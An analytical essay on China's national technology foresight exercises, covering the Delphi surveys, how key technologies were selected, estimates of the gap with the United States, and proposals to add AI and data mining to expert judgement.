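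In 2007 MOST compiled the results into China's first national technology roadmap. It has four levels: national needs, strategic tasks, key technologies and development priorities. Li counts 5 needs, 30 tasks and 90 key technologies. For each key technology, the ministry's team assessed the research base, the gap with advanced countries and the time needed to realize it.

Unlike a ranking, the roadmap let planners see what a technology was for and which others served the same task. However, in Li's account, the key technologies came from the experts' answers and the SWOT analysis, while panels discussed and confirmed the needs and tasks. If the technologies were selected first, the panels were partly finding purposes for technologies already on the list. Li warns that the survey's nine fields may limit the roadmap's use.

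### Did the planners use the results?

Gong and Cheng write that the fourth exercise was meant to help draw up and carry out the long-term plan for 2006–2020. This is hard to reconcile with Mu's remark that foresight had no systematic link to policymaking before 2012.

The remark may apply mainly to CAS, because the products Mu lists with it are the academy's own books and reports, along with occasional involvement in work such as the eleventh five-year plan. Even if Mu meant the ministry too, the survey could still have influenced it informally. Wu reports that MOST's planning department set up the group that directed the survey, so the results could easily have reached the department.

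The timing also makes it possible that the surveys influenced the long-term plan. MOST's team published its report on the first three fields in January 2004 and on the next three in May 2005, months before the government announced the plan. Tsujino and Yokoo point out that the nine fields cover most of the plan's 11 major areas. This overlap is weak evidence of influence, because almost any national plan would include energy, health and manufacturing. For the three fields that MOST added in autumn 2005, the plan may even have influenced the survey.

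The order of the plan's areas gives some reason to doubt that the government took its broad priorities from the survey, because it would then probably have started with information technology. Tsujino and Yokoo list energy first, then water and mineral resources, then the environment. In the survey, these subjects belonged to the two fields with the lowest average importance. However, the order may mean little, and the scores were better suited to comparing topics within a field.

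Li makes the most specific claim about how the results were used, saying that the eleventh science and technology plan partly adopted those of the roadmap. The plan period began in 2006, a year before the ministry compiled the roadmap, so the planners probably worked from the survey or early lists of key technologies. Johnston had warned in 2005 that a high ranking in a Delphi survey does not lead directly to investment, and recommended looking at research spending as well. Doing that here would require the internal lists of key technologies and a record of what the government funded under each.

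## The fifth and sixth exercises: measuring the gap first, then surveying and selecting

In the fourth exercise, experts judged how far China lagged and how important each technology was in a single questionnaire. In the fifth exercise, which ran from 2013 to 2015, CASTED made judging the lag a separate first stage, in which experts compared Chinese technologies with foreign ones. The researchers then ran a two-round Delphi survey and finally selected key technologies. Mu lists a separate report for each stage.

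Wang Hongguang, a researcher at CASTED, argued that China must know its present level, whom it trails and by how much before it can decide where to direct its efforts, as 沈 (2016) reports in 文汇报. The exercise looked only five to ten years ahead, according to Tsujino (2015) in *中国の技術予測活動の動向*. Experts from each field presented their comparisons at a meeting in Beijing in February 2014, so they had at least preliminary results early in the year of the survey.

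Sources differ on whether there were 12, 13 or 14 fields. Tsujino lists 12, which are the nine from the fourth exercise plus transport, oceans, and earth observation and navigation. Mu adds urbanisation, making 13. 沈 gives 14, as does 陈 (2016) in the Science and Technology Daily article *10年后，科技与你这样相遇*. The fourteenth field probably comes from splitting "resources and environment", which Mu treats as one field and 陈 discusses as two.

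### From 10,000 technologies to 100

Mu describes the selection as a list that shrank in steps:

| Step | Technologies | Share kept from the previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Collected | over 10,000 | – |
| Selected as candidates | 2,087 | about 21% |
| Adjusted | 1,737 | 83% |
| "Measured" and chosen | 428 | 25% |
| Key technologies of the fields | 280 | 65% |
| National key technologies | 100 | 36% |

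The survey answers probably mattered most in the cut from 1,737 to 428. Mu doesn't explain the earlier adjustment from 2,087 to 1,737, which may have come between the two questionnaire rounds.

沈 reports that 31,000 experts filled in 116,000 questionnaires. 陈 gives similar totals but counts the experts in "person-times", so anyone who answered in both rounds may be counted twice. If every expert answered in both rounds, there were about 15,500 people, still far more than in the fourth exercise. The organisers could handle so many because they ran the survey online for the first time.

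Even so, each technology may have received fewer answers than before. If each questionnaire covered one technology and the two rounds covered 2,087 and 1,737 technologies, each technology received about 30 answers per round. In the fourth exercise, the last three of the six documented fields averaged 107 answers per technology. With 30 answers, a handful of enthusiasts can noticeably shift a score. But an expert who answers on only three or four technologies can stick to familiar ones and is less likely to tire than one asked about a whole field.

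### New questions and a page of scores

Mu lists seven subjects from the survey: realization time, cost, the approach to research and development (R&D), the source of R&D funding, links with other fields, patent restrictions, and the target, meaning the position China should aim for, such as "ahead" or "parallel". The fourth exercise had asked about China's own intellectual property, but the new patent question apparently concerned patents held by others that might be an obstacle.

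Mu also reproduces part of a score table, with codes instead of names:

| Technology | Importance | R&D level | Patent restriction | Type | Target |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0801001 | 91 | 79 | 29 | Foundation | Ahead |
| 0801002 | 94 | 75 | 47 | Foundation | Parallel |
| 0801003 | 94 | 76 | 33 | Foundation | Parallel |
| 0801004 | 98 | 75 | 33 | Public welfare | Parallel |
| 0801005 | 89 | 90 | 23 | Public welfare | Ahead |
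| 0801006 | 95 | 75 | 58 | Foundation | Parallel |
| 0801007 | 88 | 78 | 29 | Foundation | Ahead |
| 0801008 | 94 | 68 | 33 | Foundation | Parallel |

The code in the first row probably stands for field 8, sub-domain 1, technology 1. The experts considered this technology very important (91) and rated China's R&D fairly highly (79). The patent score of 29 presumably means foreign patents were only a modest obstacle. The target was for China to be ahead. Mu gives no formulas, so it is unclear what a score of 100 would mean in any column.

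Of the eight technologies, the three with the target "ahead" have the highest R&D scores and the lowest patent and importance scores. The target seems to depend more on what China could achieve than on where leadership would matter most. Eight technologies, probably all from one sub-domain, are too few to tell whether this was true of the whole survey.

### How the panel chose

Mu gives four principles for selecting national key technologies. A technology had to be "scientific" (at the frontier of world science or the core of global competition), "advanced" (China could take a leading role), "significant" for the economy, society or the environment, and "realizable" (China could develop or industrialize it within ten years).

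Only the third principle had numerical thresholds. The economic thresholds were 30, 50 and 100 billion yuan. The social benefit thresholds were 100 million, 500 million and 1 billion, but Mu gives no unit. These are probably numbers of people, because 陈 reports that one technology for purifying drinking water would benefit more than 200 million people. Mu gives no thresholds for the environment, only concerns such as water safety and air pollution.

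Whether a technology meets the economic thresholds depends heavily on what is counted. 陈 reports that technology for rare-earth materials could add up to 30 billion yuan a year in new output and bring 500 billion to related industries. The first figure barely reaches the lowest threshold, while the second is five times the highest. The second principle is also awkward, because a strict reading would exclude technologies that China badly needs but has little hope of leading.

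An expert panel made the final choice at a meeting, so the principles guided the discussion but did not determine the list. According to 陈, the 100 technologies consisted of 40 "major breakthroughs" and 60 with "major benefits". 陈 also counts 30 technologies worth 100 billion yuan and 53 worth 50 billion. If these are separate groups within the 100, at least 23 of the 40 breakthroughs also met one of these economic thresholds.

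CASTED also looked for ideas that most experts would miss. These included "disruptive" technologies, such as cancer vaccines, and "non-consensus" ones, such as control of cell ageing and synthetic life, which only a few scientists pursue and most experts do not yet accept. This search could make up for minority views being lost in the median. But 陈 does not explain how the researchers told a neglected good idea from a bad one, which a vote cannot do.

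In *Technology foresight in China*, Li, Chen and Kou (2017) reviewed the Chinese exercises and divided their history into periods of exploration, rapid development and maturation. They found that planners now used foresight widely, but concluded that the methods and their application to planning had to improve.

### Leading, parallel or following

The experts judged whether China was leading, parallel with the leading countries or following in each technology. Mu reports 195 technologies as leading (17 per cent), 355 as parallel (31 per cent) and 599 as following (52 per cent). These total 1,149, whereas 陈 says that experts assessed 1,426. 沈 gives slightly different shares, 30 per cent parallel and 54 per cent following, which may be based on the larger set.

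In the fourth exercise, the experts put China level or ahead in 4 per cent of topics. The rise to 48 per cent in the fifth surely reflects some real progress, but the two figures are not comparable because the topics, fields and answer categories had changed. An expert who thought China was a year behind might have ticked "about five years" in the fourth exercise and "parallel" in the fifth.

Mu also reports that China's overall technological level was about 68.4 per cent of that of the United States. Neither Mu nor 沈, who rounds the figure to 68, explains the calculation. Most likely the experts scored each technology with the United States at 100, and the researchers averaged the scores. Such a percentage needs a meaningful zero, and technology has no obvious one. The figure can hardly mean that Chinese products work 68.4 per cent as well, or that China has covered that share of the distance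 in time.

Even then, the three categories don't show how far behind the following technologies are. If every leading or parallel technology scored 100, the 599 following ones would have to average about 39 for the overall average to be 68.4. If parallel technologies scored 80 instead, the following ones would average about 51. Scoring the leading technologies above 100 would change the result again. The overall average also depends on which technologies are on the list, because adding ten at which China excels would raise it even if China's abilities stayed the same.

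In CAE's survey for 2040, 周 and colleagues report that China was level with the rest of the world in more than half of the technologies, yet most R&D scores were between 30 and 60. A technology can therefore be rated "parallel" with a middling score, at least on CAE's scale. The figure of 68.4 per cent is a poor measure of distance, though it could help track change if CASTED repeated the same questions on the same technologies.

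### Can Chinese experts judge the gap?

Chinese researchers have criticised this reliance on experts. 刘, 周 and 廖 (2016), in *大数据分析方法在战略性新兴产业技术预见中的应用*, argue that foresight built mainly on the Delphi method tends to be subjective and weak in reliability and validity. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, in *Research on Technology Foresight Method Based on Intelligent Convergence*, write that the method is "increasingly questioned". Both papers propose alternatives, and neither criticism is specific to the fifth exercise.

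Judging a gap is harder than judging importance because it requires equal knowledge of both sides. A Chinese engineer may know a domestic laboratory's unpublished results but only the published results of an American company, which would make China look better than it is. An engineer who reads about the best foreign products and sees every fault in the local ones may underrate China instead. Surveying more experts would not correct either error if most of them shared it.

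The ministry also had a stake in the result. Mu's first conclusion from the evaluation is that the gap had generally narrowed since 2006, when MOST's own long-term plan began. This may well be true, but Mu gives no 2006 figure on the same scale.

CASTED's researchers supplemented the survey with other methods, which 陈 says included analysis of papers and patents, data mining and site visits. 沈 puts the number of supporting methods at 16. Experts who have seen the patent record are less likely to overlook a foreign competitor. However, 陈 describes the comparison as an evaluation by experts and does not say whether a poor patent record could override their judgement.

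Papers and patents would not settle the question anyway. *How China Is Outperforming the United States in Critical Technologies* (2025), from the American think tank ITIF, finds that China is far ahead of the United States in most critical technologies when measured by scientific publications. *国家科技竞争力测度、演进与国际比较*, a Chinese comparison of 34 countries, rates China's overall strength highly but finds the country far behind the leaders on the quality of its output. Both use later data than the fifth exercise, so they can't show that its experts were wrong. A better test would have been to give the same list to foreign specialists and see where the two groups disagreed.

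### The sixth exercise

The sixth exercise began in 2018 and covered "16+1" fields, which Yuan does not name. The best-documented change is in its leadership. MOST headed a leading group with members from ten other ministries and commissions, including those for finance, industry and health, and from CAS, CAE and the China Association for Science and Technology.

This arrangement gave the bodies that would have to fund or carry out the plans a say in the forecast. That could make them more willing to use the results, but it could also encourage each ministry to defend its own technologies, although Yuan gives no evidence either way.

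Little else is public. Yuan's 2022 slides don't include the number of experts or topics, the questionnaire or the list of selected technologies. Neither MOST nor CASTED appears to have published the results by December 2026. Secrecy is a plausible reason. *China's Roadmap to Becoming a Science, Technology, and Innovation Great Power* (Cheung, Naughton and Hagt, 2022) points out that the government published the long-term plan for 2006–2020 in full but not its successor for 2021–2035, which the sixth exercise was meant to inform. It also describes a clampdown on information about science, technology and national security.

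MOST does not appear to have announced a seventh exercise either, although the fifteenth five-year plan began in 2026. It may have run one without publicity or drawn on other work. The report "Tech Predictions and Future Visions 2049" is a separate project, though the Chinese state broadcaster CGTN (2025) presented it as the country's first comprehensive effort to outline long-term technological prospects.

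### Data tools, proposed and in use

In slides from 2022, Yuan recommends that China should in future combine artificial intelligence and big data with the work of expert groups, so the slides are not evidence that the sixth exercise did this. In *Navigating Expert-AI Synergy in Technology Foresight*, Yuan (2025) also suggests using AI to scan papers and patents for new topics, simulate future scenarios and estimate demand from social media.

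Yuan concedes that experts bring personal bias, but argues that foresight must rely on them because they understand how a technology works and what problems it should solve. Yuan also faults AI because large datasets contain misleading signals, the methods are costly, and nobody may be able to explain a result or take responsibility for it. The 2025 slides show a Delphi questionnaire with 14 items, most of them similar to those in the fourth exercise, but Yuan does not say whether the sixth exercise used it.

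Other Chinese bodies already use such tools. *新能源、新智造* (张 and 吴, 2026) reports that the organisers of a forum founded by the China Association for Science and Technology used large AI models to simulate scenarios and work backwards from them. The organisers also mined papers and patents, and experts then reviewed the resulting list of ten technologies. *报告显示40项技术有望孕育未来创新方向* (温 and 钟, 2026) reports that the Institute of Scientific and Technical Information of China selected 40 technologies by combining data mining with expert assessment. Both are annual lists of promising technologies, made without the large surveys used in MOST's exercises.

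CAE's study for 2040, which began in 2021, is much better documented. Its researchers built an online platform that analyses patents and papers. An algorithm suggested candidate technologies, and experts revised the list and added their own. The first questionnaire round covered 897 technologies and the second covered 922.

In the first round, 2,362 of 7,025 invited experts took part, and in the second, 2,925 of 9,839 did. At least 563 people in the second round had not answered the first. They could see the earlier results but had no first answer to reconsider, so a change between the rounds may reflect new respondents as much as changed minds. *中国工程科技信息与电子领域2035技术预见研究* (安, 李 and colleagues, 2017) also reports differences between the rounds of CAE's previous study, for 2035, on important topics such as big data and advanced computing.

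The 2040 questionnaire had 12 questions, two fewer than its predecessor, because the researchers had found some of the old ones redundant. They added four possible obstacles: the need for a scientific breakthrough, harm or ethical risk, foreign restrictions, and economic feasibility. They also estimated separate realization dates for China and the world. China's dates were generally up to four years later, and a gap in years is easier to interpret than a percentage of the American level.

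Before drawing up the new list, CAE asked experts to reassess the technologies from the 2035 study. They judged how mature each one was, how far it had been realized and whether it still mattered. They recommended dropping about 17 per cent and revising about 20 per cent. 周 and colleagues do not say how many of the dropped technologies had succeeded and how many no longer seemed promising.
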